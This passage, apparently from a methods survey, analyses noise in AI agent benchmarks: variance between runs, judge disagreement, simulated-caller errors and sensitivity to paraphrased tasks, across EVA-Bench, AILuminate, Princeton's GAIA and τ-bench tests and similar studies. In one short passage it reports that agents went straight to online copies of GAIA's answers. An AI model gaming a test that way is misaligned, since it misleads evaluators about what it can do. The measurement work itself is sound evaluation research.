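| Task completion | 33.2–47.3 | 52.7–66.8 | – |
| Caller authentication | 12.1–30.3 | 69.7–87.9 | – |
| Conversation completed | 0.0–14.9 | 85.1–100.0 | – |
| Timing of replies | 7.1–21.6 | 78.4–92.9 | – |

Programs score the last four metrics, so they have no judge noise. On the judged metrics, runs account for 40.4% to 80.4% of the variance and judge repeats for 5.5% to 37.5%. Scenarios account for 0.0% to 47.3% across all nine metrics, and for at most 41.9% on the judged ones. Bogavelli and colleagues write that run variance consistently exceeded scenario variance, and it did in 33 of the 34 combinations of metric and system. The exception is faithfulness for OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5, where scenarios account for 41.9% of the variance and runs for 40.4%.

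The researchers fitted each system separately, so the scenario share mixes difficulty common to all systems with difficulty specific to one. A second analysis, across the four systems, separated the two and found median shares of 8% for common difficulty and 11% for system-specific difficulty. Comparing two systems on the same scenarios would therefore remove only part of the scenario noise.

The researchers also tested whether runs varied more than gradings. For each scenario, they subtracted the standard deviation between gradings from the standard deviation between runs. If neither source were larger, these differences would be as likely to be negative as positive, so the researchers flipped their signs at random 10,000 times and counted how often the average was at least as high as the real one. This share, the p-value, was below 0.0001 for all 16 combinations of four judged metrics and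 four systems. When they split the data by domain, 43 of 48 tests also had p-values below 0.0001. Four of the other five concerned accuracy of speech, which hardly varied for the systems that process audio directly.

This test shows which source of variance is larger, but not that the smaller one is negligible. It also slightly favours the researchers' conclusion, because their estimate of the variance between runs still includes a third of the judge's variance.

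### The simulated caller

As in τ-bench, both the agent and the simulated caller (here GPT-5.1) contribute to the variation between runs. Bogavelli and colleagues attribute all of it to the agent, but their design cannot separate the two sources.

EVA-Bench limits the caller's influence in two ways. First, each caller follows a decision tree, with rules such as accepting an earlier flight only if it costs less than $200 extra. Second, each call goes through automatic checks before scoring. A program checks that the call ended properly, GPT-5.2 checks for five kinds of caller error, and another model checks the audio for garbled speech. If a call fails any check, the system discards it and reruns the scenario.

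Caller errors forced a new run in 12.0% of trials. Of 714 calls flagged for the caller's behaviour, the caller hung up too early in 64%, departed from the decision tree in 53% and withheld necessary information in 29%, with many calls having more than one fault. Without the checks, some of these calls would have counted as agent failures and increased the run variance. The checks don't remove ordinary variation, such as a caller giving the same details in a different order.

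Discarding calls may also inflate the scores of weak agents. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng et al., 2026) tested agents on 258 tasks that involve reading images and operating simulated apps for a simulated user. Across 18 sets of runs, the success rates of agents and simulated users correlated at 0.81. Ma and colleagues attribute the correlation to agents that confuse the user by ignoring questions or repeating failed actions. If voice agents cause caller errors in the same way, EVA-Bench's checks remove some of the calls that the agent handled worst.

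When Ma and colleagues left out the tasks on which the simulated user had failed, GPT-5.4's success rate rose from 41.5% to 45.8%, while KIMI 2.6's barely changed. This check is rough because their judge was poor at recognising such failures. It flagged 21 conversations in a sample of 100, and a human annotator agreed with only four of those flags.

### How much the judge's noise matters

Bogavelli and colleagues conclude that their scores reflect agent behaviour and not measurement noise. For a system's average score, their data support this as far as judge repeat noise is concerned. With one grading per run, the standard error of the Gemma system's average faithfulness is

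√(0.048/213 + 0.068/1065 + 0.030/1065) = 0.018

This gives a 95% margin of 3.5 points on a scale of 0 to 100, the same as the published margin. A perfectly consistent judge would reduce it only to 3.3 points.

The metrics scored by a program instead of a judge provide further support, since runs accounted for more than half of the variance in task completion. *AgentLens* (2026) found a similar pattern in coding agents. Over five repeats of one evaluation, the overall score had a standard deviation of 0.94 points out of 100, and 60.5% of its variance came from formal verification of the finished work, not from judges' scores. The agent passed this verification every time on 15 of 32 test items, some of the time on 16, and never on the remaining one.

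Judge noise matters more for a single conversation. Faithfulness grades can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, and any disagreement among three such grades has a variance of at least 1/12, so an average variance of 0.030 means that up to 36% of the Gemma system's runs received mixed grades. A company that uses the judge to find individual bad calls would notice these disagreements, even though they hardly affect the average.

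Like the ICC, the percentages in the table depend on the total variance. The judge accounts for 37.5% of the Gemma system's variance in conciseness and 20.6% in faithfulness, but the variance it adds is about ten times larger in faithfulness (0.030, against 0.003). Its share is higher in conciseness because conciseness scores, which are averages over many replies, vary little overall.

Bogavelli and colleagues also did not decompose the variance of the pass rates that the benchmark ranks systems by. A call passes on accuracy only if the database is correct and both faithfulness and accuracy of speech reach a threshold. Some differences between systems are no larger than the noise. The top three accuracy pass rates were 50.4%, 49.0% and 46.7%, with 95% margins of 4 to 5 points each.

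A related calculation understates the run noise in the pass rates. To see how many runs are enough, the researchers repeatedly drew subsets of each scenario's five runs and recalculated the accuracy pass rate. For the median system, 95% of the results fell within a range of 8.5 points with one run per scenario, 3.4 with three and zero with five. The range shrinks to zero because larger subsets of the same five runs overlap more, but five new runs would not give exactly the same pass rate. Dividing the range by √(1 − k/5), where k is the number of runs drawn, corrects for the overlap and gives 9.5 points for one run and 5.4 for three. Five runs should then give about 4.2.

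These figures come from repeated runs of the same judge, and using a different judge could add much more variance, as the section on the AILuminate study explains. To check the judges' accuracy, Bogavelli and colleagues compared them with two expert linguists on 63 conversations per metric. The judges agreed with the linguists about as well as the linguists agreed with each other. However, on the three metrics graded from text, the linguists saw the candidate judges' assessments before giving their own, which may have raised the agreement.

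### Three re-runs and three re-gradings

Ma and colleagues used the same approach with fewer repeats. They ran the full MM-ToolSandBox three times for each of two models, each time with new agents, new simulated users and new grades. Separately, they had the judge, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, grade one saved set of runs three times. The table gives the standard deviation of the success rate, in percentage points.

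| Model | Three full re-runs | Three gradings of saved runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.21 | 0.95 |
| KIMI 2.6 | 0.70 | 0.79 |

A full re-run includes a new grading, so its true variance must be at least as large as that of grading alone. For GPT-5.4, subtracting the grading variance from the re-run variance leaves 1.21² − 0.95² = 0.56, or a standard deviation of about 0.75 points for the agent and simulated user together. For KIMI 2.6, the same subtraction gives −0.13, which is impossible for a variance.

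The likely explanation is chance. If scores are normally distributed, a standard deviation calculated from three values has a 95% interval from about half to six times the estimate. For KIMI's 0.70, that interval runs from 0.4 to 4.4 points. Ma and colleagues conclude that both sources of noise are small, but three totals are too few to establish that.

Three totals are also too few to show which source of variance is larger. EVA-Bench found that the standard deviation for faithfulness was roughly twice as large for full re-runs as for gradings alone. If the true ratio were two, gradings would still look more variable in one experiment out of five with three repeats of each. An evaluator would need about 15 repeats of each to detect such a difference 80% of the time.

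EVA-Bench also has only three gradings per run, but its estimates are far more precise because they use the variance within each of 1,065 runs. Each run provides two independent comparisons between gradings, for a total of 2,130, whereas Ma and colleagues' three totals provide only two. Ma and colleagues could make much better use of the same data by calculating the variance for each of the 258 tasks and then averaging, as Wang recommends for run noise.

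### Judges with several steps

Some judging pipelines add further sources of noise between the agent and its score. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes such a pipeline for web pages written by a coding agent. A planning model lists actions a user might take, such as clicking a button, and a browser carries them out and records what happens. A judge then scores frames from the recording together with the code.

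The nested model extends to this case with one variance for each step. An evaluator who saves every intermediate result can again work backwards from the last step. Regrading a saved recording measures the judge's noise. Replaying the saved actions on the same page adds rendering noise, for example if the sampled frames show an animation at a different moment. Making a new plan for the same page adds the planner's noise, and having the agent write a new page adds the agent's.

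The Qwen Team also tested a simpler judge that scores screenshots and code against a checklist. On 671 web tasks, six versions of this judge ranked eight models almost identically, although stricter instructions lowered the scores. But the judge matched human preferences in only 34% to 41% of 15,698 comparisons. As with faithfulness in EVA-Bench, averages over hundreds of tasks can be stable even when single judgements are not.

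For tasks that involve building a whole code repository, the Qwen Team's judge is itself an agent, which explores the code over several rounds before scoring it. Such a judge's results also vary between runs. When picking the best of several attempts, Claude Opus 4.7 was right 70.4% of the time and Qwen 3.7 Plus 67.3%. But the accuracy of Qwen 3.7 Plus varied by about 10 points either way between repeats, so a single trial of each could easily have ranked the two judges in the wrong order.

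## Several judges on the same answers: the AILuminate study

In EVA-Bench, the same judge graded each call three times. This shows how consistent the judge is, but a consistent judge can still be strict or lenient, and an evaluator can only detect that by comparing the judge with something else. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had several judges score the same answers and calculated how much of the error in the result came from the choice of judge.

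AILuminate, a benchmark from the non-profit MLCommons, tests whether chatbots give unsafe replies in 12 categories, such as hate speech and self-harm. Messing put 36 of its prompts to four models and dropped three refusals, which left 141 items, each a prompt with one model's answer. The models did not use tools or act over several steps, so these are not agent runs. Each model answered each prompt only once, so the study cannot measure run noise.

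Three language models judged every answer safe or unsafe. Each used five versions of the judging instructions, or judge prompts, and repeated its judgments eight times. They rated 94% of the answers safe and disagreed mostly about the rest, such as whether a refusal was adequate. MLCommons paid Messing's salary for this work. It now scores AILuminate with a purpose-built evaluator, so the results below do not describe the official scores.

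### Main effects and interactions

| Source of error | Share of error variance |
|---|---|
| Judges | 43.8% |
| Items | 20.8% |
| Items × judges | 16.7% |
| Judge prompts × judges | 12.4% |
| Everything else | 6.3% |

These percentages are shares of the error in the average safety score over all the items, whereas the EVA-Bench percentages were shares of the variance of single grades. Judge repeat noise is large in a single verdict here too, but it mostly averages out over the items and contributes less than 0.5% of the error in the average.

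The 43.8% is a main effect, meaning that some judges pass more answers than others across the whole set. The 16.7% is an interaction, meaning that the judges disagree about particular answers in ways that their overall strictness does not explain. Messing suggests recalibrating or removing a judge whose average is far from the others', and reviewing individual cases if the disagreement is about particular items.

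The 12.4% is also an interaction. Rewording the instructions had almost no effect on the judges as a group (less than 0.5%), but it moved individual judges in different directions.

The three terms that involve judges add up to 73%. When Messing left out each judge in turn, the total stayed between 68% and 83%, so the large share does not depend on any single judge. But three judges are a very small sample for estimating how much judges vary. As with the three re-runs of MM-ToolSandBox, the true standard deviation could plausibly be from half the estimate to six times it.

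### Why more items do not help

Suppose M judges each score the same N items. Leaving out the judge prompts and repeat noise, the error variance of the average score is

σ²(items)/N + σ²(judges)/M + σ²(items × judges)/(N × M)

A lenient judge raises the scores of all the items, so averaging over more items doesn't reduce the effect of that leniency. Only averaging over more judges does, which is why the judge term is divided by the number of judges, M, rather than the number of items, N.

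*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for this effect. Five models answered the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, and judged one another's answers on a scale of 1 to 10. For a single score of a GPT-5.2 answer, the variance between questions was 0.634 and the variance between judges was 0.339. Averaging over the 80 questions reduces the question variance to 0.008, but with only one judge, the judge variance remains 0.339. The choice of judge then accounts for about 96% of the error.

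The usual confidence interval is based on the spread of scores across items and leaves out variation between judges, so it becomes less trustworthy as items are added. For example, judges' leniency might have a standard deviation of 2 points, while 100 items scored by one judge give a standard error of 4 points from the items alone.

| Items | Standard error reported | True standard error | How often a "95%" interval is right |
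|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 92% |
| 1,600 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 62% |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 30% |

Messing observed this in a simulation based on 4,676 contests from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. Three judges had scored each contest under five judge prompts, and the average of all 15 combinations served as the truth. Intervals based on one judge and one prompt contained the truth about as often as they should with 100 contests, but only 78% of the time with 2,000.

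### Fixed and random judges

A judge's leniency counts as error only if the result is meant to hold for other judges too. If a company always uses the same three judges and reports only how those three rate a model, statisticians call the judges fixed. If the company claims that any competent judge would give a similar rating, its three judges are a sample of all competent judges, and statisticians call them random.

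Zhu and colleagues give a formula that covers the cases in between. If an evaluator picks K judges at random from a pool of P, and the average over the whole pool is the target, the judge term is

σ²(judges)/K × (P − K)/(P − 1)

This is zero when the evaluator uses the whole pool and close to σ²(judges)/K when the pool is very large. Messing's intervals always allow for new judges, so they are too wide for a fixed panel, where they contained the true value 99% to 100% of the time in simulations.

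### A decision study

A decision study uses estimated variance components to predict the error of designs that nobody has run. Messing compared 360 designs for the AILuminate items. With three judges, three judge prompts and no repeats, the standard error was 49% lower than with one judge and one prompt, but the design needed nine times as many judge calls. The full design, with five prompts and eight repeats, needed 120 times as many calls as the one-judge, one-prompt design and lowered the standard error by only another 5%.

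The published shares roughly reproduce this result if they describe the full design. Reducing three judges to one triples the judge term, and reducing five prompts and three judges to one of each multiplies the prompts × judges term by 15.

| Source of error | 5 prompts, 3 judges | 1 prompt, 1 judge | 3 prompts, 3 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 43.8 | 131.4 | 43.8 |
| Items | 20.8 | 20.8 | 20.8 |
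| Items × judges | 16.7 | 50.1 | 16.7 |
| Judge prompts × judges | 12.4 | 186.0 | 20.7 |
| Total | 93.7 | 388.3 | 102.0 |

The standard error is proportional to the square root of the total, so it falls by 49% (√(102.0/388.3) ≈ 0.51). By the same arithmetic, collecting ten times as many items with one judge and one prompt would lower it by only 9%. Using three judges with one prompt would lower it by 39% at three times the cost.

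Most of the 49% gain comes from spending more. When Messing held the budget constant and traded items for judges, the gain was only 9%. The table implies about 25% for 47 items and three judges, so the table is a rough reconstruction, perhaps because it omits the smaller terms.

The best design also depends on the test. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that needs no judge, differences between questions made up about 80% of the error, and the recommendation from the decision study was to use more questions. Messing therefore advises running a small pilot on the evaluator's own test before choosing a design.

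### How many judges a ranking needs

As with the raters in Brennan's writing test, a uniformly strict judge does not change a ranking. A judge that favours particular systems does, and Messing's model has no term for this. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured it by treating the system as the object of measurement. Nine judges scored answers from 42 systems (14 models with three prompt configurations each) on a scale of 0 to 5, three times each. With I items and J judges, the error variance for a ranking is

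σ²(systems × items)/I + σ²(systems × judges)/J + (remaining variance)/(I × J)

With a single judge and an unlimited number of items, only the systems × judges term is left in the error, so the generalizability coefficient cannot exceed

σ²(systems) / (σ²(systems) + σ²(systems × judges))

This is the ceiling for one judge. The table gives Anand's estimates for four sets of items and the number of judges needed to reach a coefficient of 0.8, a conventional standard, with 30 items.

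| Items | Ceiling, nine judges admitted | Judges needed | Ceiling, six judges admitted | Judges needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 25 | 0.798 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 7 | 0.829 | 3 |
| Anand's own set | 0.746 | 2 | 0.929 | 1 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 2 | 0.918 | 1 |

The six judges are current models from two developers. The other three are a deliberately weak model, an older model, and a second copy of one of the six, accessed through a different provider. Anand included these three to study how judges vary, but treats the results from the six as the main ones because few evaluators would choose the other three. Saying that a benchmark needs five judges, or 25, therefore means little without specifying which judges qualify.

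The figure of 25 judges also depends on having only 30 items. On MT-Bench the variance between systems is 0.044, so a coefficient of 0.8 allows an error variance of at most a quarter of that, or 0.011. With 30 items, the systems × items term alone is 0.0095, so it takes many judges to keep the rest of the error within the remaining 0.0015. With 60 items, the same formula gives about six judges. Having too few of either items or judges limits how much adding more of the other can help.

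The scoring method matters as much as the number of judges. Anand repeated the MT-Bench test with the benchmark's own instructions, 1-to-10 scale and reference answers for some questions. On matched material, the ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798 and the number of judges needed fell from 18 to 3.

In a smaller experiment, four judges chose between a system's answer and one from a fixed baseline instead of giving scores. The ceiling rose to 0.986, and one judge was enough. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Evaluators can balance out this bias by running each comparison in both orders.

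### Agent tests in which judges disagree, and agree

*TraderBench* (Yuan, Xu et al., 2026) tested agents on financial tasks and had three models judge the same saved responses from one GPT-5.2 agent.

| Part of the test | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge retrieval | 78.2 | 50.6 | 49.4 | 28.8 |
| Analytical reasoning | 81.7 | 87.3 | 68.3 | 19.0 |
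| Options trading | 58.8 | 62.1 | 55.7 | 6.4 |
| Crypto trading | 47.1 | 47.4 | 47.4 | 0.3 |
| Overall | 66.5 | 61.9 | 55.2 | 11.3 |

The overall range of 11.3 points is more than half the gap between the best and worst of the 12 models on the leaderboard. Applying a fixed correction to each judge's scores would not make them agree, because Gemini was by far the most lenient judge on knowledge retrieval but GPT-5.2 was more lenient than Gemini on reasoning. The evidence is thin, though, because the study tested only one agent and the knowledge section had 18 tasks.

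*OmniaBench* (2026) found much closer agreement. Five judges scored 1,102 agent runs on everyday and business tasks, and the ICC for absolute agreement on total scores was 0.78. All five gave the same verdict on 86.3% of 9,808 individual criteria. Agreement on whether an agent passed may be lower, because an agent passes a task only if it meets every criterion. The published votes imply that two judges disagree on about 6.4% of criteria. The average run had nine criteria, so if disagreements were independent, two judges would agree on all of them in about 55% of runs.

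Judges agreed least on material with no right answer. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), models from several families judged emotional-support conversations, which were short chats with a simulated user and no tool use. The noise between judges was about 15 times the noise between repeat scorings by the same judge (1.439 against 0.095).

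*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, gives a much lower ratio of 2 to 4, but its figures are standard deviations. Squaring the ratio gives a variance ratio of roughly 5 to 17, which is in line with Huang and colleagues if their noise figures are variances.

Checkable facts probably explain part of the contrast. In TraderBench, a formula calculates the crypto score from trading results, so the 0.3-point range doesn't measure agreement between judges. Among the judged sections, options trading had the smallest range, and Yuan and colleagues suggest that its numerical answers left the judges less discretion. In *WorldBench* (2026), a multilingual agent test, programs do most of the scoring and judges handle only two of seven functions. Three judges agreed on 94.1% of items, and the choice of judge changed pass rates by at most 2.4 points without changing the ranking of agents.

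A detailed rubric, or set of grading criteria, should also help, because it replaces one broad judgment with many narrow ones. OmniaBench gives its judges a list of criteria that an agent either meets or fails. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, found that judges were steadier on yes-or-no safety verdicts than on essay marks from 1 to 6. However, the two tasks also differed in subject, and each test used only ten samples.

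Better evidence comes from experiments that changed the rubric and kept the material the same. When Huang and colleagues rewrote a rubric so that judges counted specific features, the standard deviation between strong judges' scores fell by 85%. A weak judge, Qwen2.5-7B, gave scores that hardly moved closer to the others. Anand's MT-Bench comparison supports the same conclusion, although it changed the instructions, scale and reference answers together.

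### The wording of the judge's instructions

Messing's results suggest that rewording the instructions affects each judge differently. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested this on recorded agent runs. They rewrote a safety policy without changing its meaning, had three people confirm that each rewrite was equivalent, and measured how often the judge's verdict changed between safe and unsafe. They then subtracted the rate at which verdicts changed when they reran the judge with identical instructions.

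GPT-5.4-mini changed 7% to 9% of its verdicts after a rewording, but it changed 6.8% with no rewording at all, so the excess was only 1.1 points. The excess was about 3.5 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and 7.6 for Gemini 3 Flash. Some kinds of rewriting had larger effects. Moving the policy's exceptions to the front added 9.1 points of changed verdicts for DeepSeek, and rearranging sentences added 10.4 for Gemini. Different judges mostly changed their verdicts on different runs, which fits the interaction that Messing found.

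Changing what the policy required had several times the effect of cosmetic changes. Switching from a strict to a lenient version changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, almost all from unsafe to safe. These figures conflict with Weng and colleagues' conclusion that judges react with comparable strength to real and cosmetic changes. For an evaluator comparing two published safety scores, the strictness of each rubric is a bigger concern than its phrasing.

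The larger model GPT-5.6 Sol changed its verdicts no more often after equivalent rewrites than when the same wording was repeated. Weng and colleagues still rate it "Fragile", partly because 31% of its changed verdicts concerned clear-cut cases. That percentage includes changes due to repeat noise, so it is weak evidence of sensitivity to wording. Results from one policy may also not hold for another. GPT-5.4-mini was the least sensitive of the four smaller judges under the first policy and the most sensitive under a second.

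### Panels, rotation and human labels

Several remedies are available, and they reduce different errors.

| Remedy | Repeat noise of a judge | Differences between judges | Bias common to all the judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating one judge | Reduces it | No effect | No effect |
| Averaging a panel | Reduces it | Reduces them | No effect |
| Rotating judges | Same as one judge per run | Reduces them | No effect |
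| Correcting with human labels | No effect | Removes average differences | Removes it if the labels are right |

Averaging k judges should divide the systems × judges variance by k. Anand checked this by forming small panels at random from the nine judges, and the observed variance was between 0.93 and 1.11 times the prediction. But the judges in a panel may not be independent. In a test with five open-weight judges, those from different model families disagreed 2.17 times as much as those from the same family. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) used four judges to find the step at which an agent went wrong, and concluded that they amounted to two lineages, one biased toward early steps and the other toward late ones. All four chose the same step in only 3 of 57 runs.

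The rule for combining votes can also introduce bias. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), four judges assessed customer-service conversations by two agents and tied on 27% of them. The panel's estimate of the gap between the agents was off by 0.5 points on retail tasks when ties counted as failures, but exaggerated the gap by 8.3 points when they counted as passes.

Rotation assigns each run to one judge, taking the judges in turn so that each scores the same number of runs. This takes no more judge calls than using one judge throughout, and each judge's average leniency relative to the panel cancels out. Zhu and colleagues compared ways of allocating five judge calls per MT-Bench question and counted how often each method ranked a different model first than the full panel did. The rate was 51% with a single judge, 33% with a random judge for each answer, 27% with all five judges on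 one answer, and 20% with rotation over five answers.

Rotation did best partly because it covered five answers per question instead of one. However, the comparison includes only the cost of judging. Agent runs can cost far more than judgments, so an evaluator who can afford only a few runs may do better to have every judge score each one.

Using a panel or rotating judges doesn't correct a bias that all the judges share. In WorldBench, all three judges were slightly more lenient than human annotators on 400 items, so their average was too lenient. Reliability can also improve more than agreement with humans. On a set of article summaries, Anand raised the generalizability coefficient from 0.71 to 0.96 by adding items and judges, but the rank correlation with experts rose only from 0.60 to 0.71. A single judge can give nearly the same verdicts each time and still disagree with the benchmark.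 In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), a judge matched its own earlier verdicts 98.2% of the time but matched τ²-bench's scoring only 56.2% of the time, although that scoring is also sometimes wrong.

To estimate a judge's bias, an evaluator needs correct labels for a sample of runs, and these usually come from people. The average difference between the judge's verdicts and theirs estimates the bias, and the evaluator can subtract it from the judge's score. If the judge and the people disagree on 6% of 400 runs, the correction has a standard error of at most √(0.06/400), or 1.2 percentage points. In *SecRespond* (2026), a test of agents that respond to security breaches, an expert graded a sample without seeing the judges' scores. The judges agreed closely with the expert but were slightly stricter. With only one expert, the comparison can't show whether the judges were too strict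 or the expert was too lenient.

Human labels can also help in choosing judges. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) regraded saved agent runs with several alternative judges. The main comparisons held under all of them, but judges that had failed a check against human labels could give quite different deception rates.

A correction estimated on one agent may be wrong for another. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Claude Opus 5.5 was too lenient towards a Claude agent's failures, while GPT-6 Sol favoured an agent built on GPT-4o. Subtracting one pooled correction from both agents' scores would leave the gap between them as biased as before, so an evaluator comparing agents needs human labels for each of them.

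## Paraphrased instructions: Princeton's agent reliability tests

The phrasing of a task can change an agent's result, just as the phrasing of a judge's instructions can change its verdict. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested this by rewording benchmark tasks to read as if someone had typed them in a hurry. The latest version of their paper, which first appeared in February 2026, covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model attempted GAIA's 165 validation questions and 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. The researchers left out the other 24 because an earlier audit had found errors in them.

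### Writing the paraphrases

GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task. The researchers defined four strengths of rewriting, from swapped synonyms to complete restructuring. For their main results, they used a style they call naturalistic, which has typos, abbreviations, missing capitals and sentence fragments. One sample question, which asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, is paraphrased as "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower? (most recent census)". In τ-bench, the simulated customer also uses the same style for the rest of the conversation.

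The researchers instructed GPT-4o to preserve all the original information. A program then removed stray formatting and discarded any paraphrase shorter than 10 characters. The protocol describes no other check.

The metric is a ratio with a ceiling of 1:

prompt robustness = min(accuracy on paraphrases / accuracy on original wording, 1)

An agent that falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.90, and one that improves scores 1. A weak agent can also score high. Claude 3 Haiku has a perfect score for prompt robustness although it completed only 20.5% of its tasks, according to Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

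The group publishes its results on the website Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The table shows the four newest models. Its GAIA figures come from the site's GAIA page, Princeton's *Benchmark*. Outcome consistency, defined in the first section, is higher when an agent's results vary less between runs.

| Model | GAIA accuracy | GAIA prompt robustness | Points lost on GAIA | GAIA outcome consistency | τ-bench prompt robustness |
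|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.91 | 5.7 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% | 0.88 | 9.5 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.2% | 0.86 | 10.7 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73.3% | 0.96 | 2.9 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The τ-bench scores of the last three models can be calculated to within about 0.02 from the tracker's averages over the two benchmarks. The Claude row is the most likely match for Opus 4.7, based on its accuracy and calibration.

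Rabanser and colleagues also made tools fail at random and changed the format of the data that tools returned. Most models scored close to 1 on both tests, so the models differed more on the paraphrasing test than on either of these.

### Comparing the losses with run noise

Even if each agent made only three runs per question in each style, variation between runs would give the loss on GAIA a standard error of about 2.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 1.6 points for the other three agents. The Gemini models lost far more than that, and GPT-5.5's loss is probably real too, but Claude's 2.9-point loss could be due to chance.

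GPT-5.5 was by far the least consistent of the four models when given the same question repeatedly in the same wording, but it lost less from paraphrasing than either Gemini model did. An evaluator therefore can't infer how sensitive an agent is to wording from how much its results vary between identical runs.

The τ-bench samples are small. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports an accuracy of 79.5%, which fits 62 successes in 78 runs, or three runs per task rather than the five the paper describes. For the older GPT-5.2, the figures in Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* fit 47 successes in 78 runs with the original prompts and 41 in 78 with reworded ones. This gives a prompt robustness of 0.872, but the drop of 7.7 percentage points is not statistically significant, because run noise alone gives it a standard error of 4.4 points.

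The ceiling of 1 also biases the score downwards. If an agent had GPT-5.2's run noise but no sensitivity to wording, its ratio would fall below 1 about half the time. Ratios above 1 would be capped, so on a test this small the agent's average score would be about 0.97, even though wording had no effect on it.

Rabanser and colleagues report that when instructions were paraphrased, most leading models lost little performance on τ-bench but several lost a lot on GAIA. They suggest this is because τ-bench allows only a narrow set of valid actions, while an agent that misreads a GAIA question may start an entirely different web search. GPT-5.5 fits this pattern, but Gemini 3.1 Pro lost about as much on both tests, and Claude Opus 4.7 lost more on τ-bench than on GAIA.

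Agents may also do worse on GAIA because those that have seen a question before, or can find its exact text online, lose that advantage when the wording changes. The researchers found many cases in which an agent went straight to an online copy of GAIA's answers. They have since blocked the common copies, but they can't block what a model learned in training.

### Subtracting the run noise

An evaluator who runs each wording several times can subtract the run noise, as the first section explained. For example, an agent might attempt one probe 10 times in each of four wordings.

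| Wording | Successes | Success rate | Variance between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 of 10 | 0.9 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 7 of 10 | 0.7 | 0.233 |
| 3 | 6 of 10 | 0.6 | 0.267 |
| 4 | 4 of 10 | 0.4 | 0.267 |

The four success rates have a variance of 0.043. The variance between runs averages 0.217, and each success rate is an average of 10 runs, so run noise contributes about 0.022, or about half of the variance in the success rates. The remaining 0.022 comes from the wording and corresponds to a standard deviation of about 15 points.

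With only one run per wording, run noise would make up 91% of the expected variance between the four scores.

Four wordings of one probe give a rough estimate of the variance, so an evaluator should average the estimates from many probes. Some probes will give negative estimates by chance. The evaluator should keep these in the average, because replacing them with zero would bias it upwards.

The same principle works for an agent's actions. *Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) compares the tools that agents call and the order in which they call them. For each task, the test measures the average similarity between two runs with the original wording, between two runs with reworded instructions, and between one run of each kind. If the wording makes no difference, runs of different kinds should be as similar as runs of the same kind. The comparison needs at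 least two runs with the original wording, but the paper's description of its experiments mentions only one. A separate test of final outputs checks for perfect agreement, so ordinary variation between runs alone can make an agent fail it.

### Shifts in every probe and shifts in some

Princeton's tests paraphrase each task separately, so the second paraphrase of one task has no particular relation to the second paraphrase of another. An evaluator can also apply the same templates to every task, for example by putting the rules before the request in one version and after it in the other. The evaluator can then distinguish a template that makes every task harder from one that suits some tasks but not others.

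In this invented example, an agent makes 40 runs at each of four probes with each template.

| Probe | Template 1 | Template 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | −30 points |
| B | 70% | 80% | +10 points |
| C | 60% | 30% | −30 points |
| D | 40% | 50% | +10 points |
| Average | 65% | 55% | −10 points |

The average fell by 10 points, but no single probe changed by that amount. The four changes have a variance of 0.053 on a scale from 0 to 1, and run noise explains only 0.011 of it. The remaining 0.043 means the probes' true changes have a standard deviation of about 21 points, so the template's effect depends heavily on the probe.

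Run noise gives the average change a standard error of 5 points on these four probes. The standard error grows to about 12 points when the result is generalized to new probes of the same kind, because the change might be quite different on another four. We therefore can't tell from this example whether template 2 is worse in general.

Princeton's metric would give this agent a score of 0.55 / 0.65, or 0.85. If template 2 had raised B and D by 30 points each, the score would have been 1 even though every probe had moved by 30 points, because the metric is a ratio of averages and the increases would have canceled the decreases.

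For an average over I probes, V templates and K runs of each combination, the wording and the runs contribute this much error variance:

σ²(templates)/V + σ²(probes × templates)/(I × V) + σ²(runs)/(I × V × K)

Adding probes doesn't reduce the first term, just as it doesn't reduce the effect of a judge's leniency, so an evaluator who suspects such a shift needs more templates. It does reduce the second term, so a benchmark's average can be stable even when its results on individual probes depend heavily on phrasing.

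### When two wordings are the same probe

Rewording a task should not change what counts as success. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, accept a rewording if the correct answer stays the same and the question keeps all the information needed to reach it. A language model checked 100 examples for each combination of benchmark and type of change. For the riskiest types, such as typos and deleted words, three experts also labelled 35 examples per combination. The rewording kept all the crucial information in 99.8% of the judged cases.

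Even a rewording that passes this check can change a question's difficulty. Another of Princeton's sample paraphrases of the Eiffel Tower question mentions France and then asks for the population of Paris. The answer is the same, but the agent no longer has to work out the country or its capital.

Small omissions can matter too. In an airline example, the customer has three checked bags, but one of the paper's stronger rewrites says only that the customer will have three bags in total. An agent might reasonably treat one as hand luggage and make a booking that τ-bench's program marks as wrong. That failure would be weak evidence that the agent struggles to understand casual speech.

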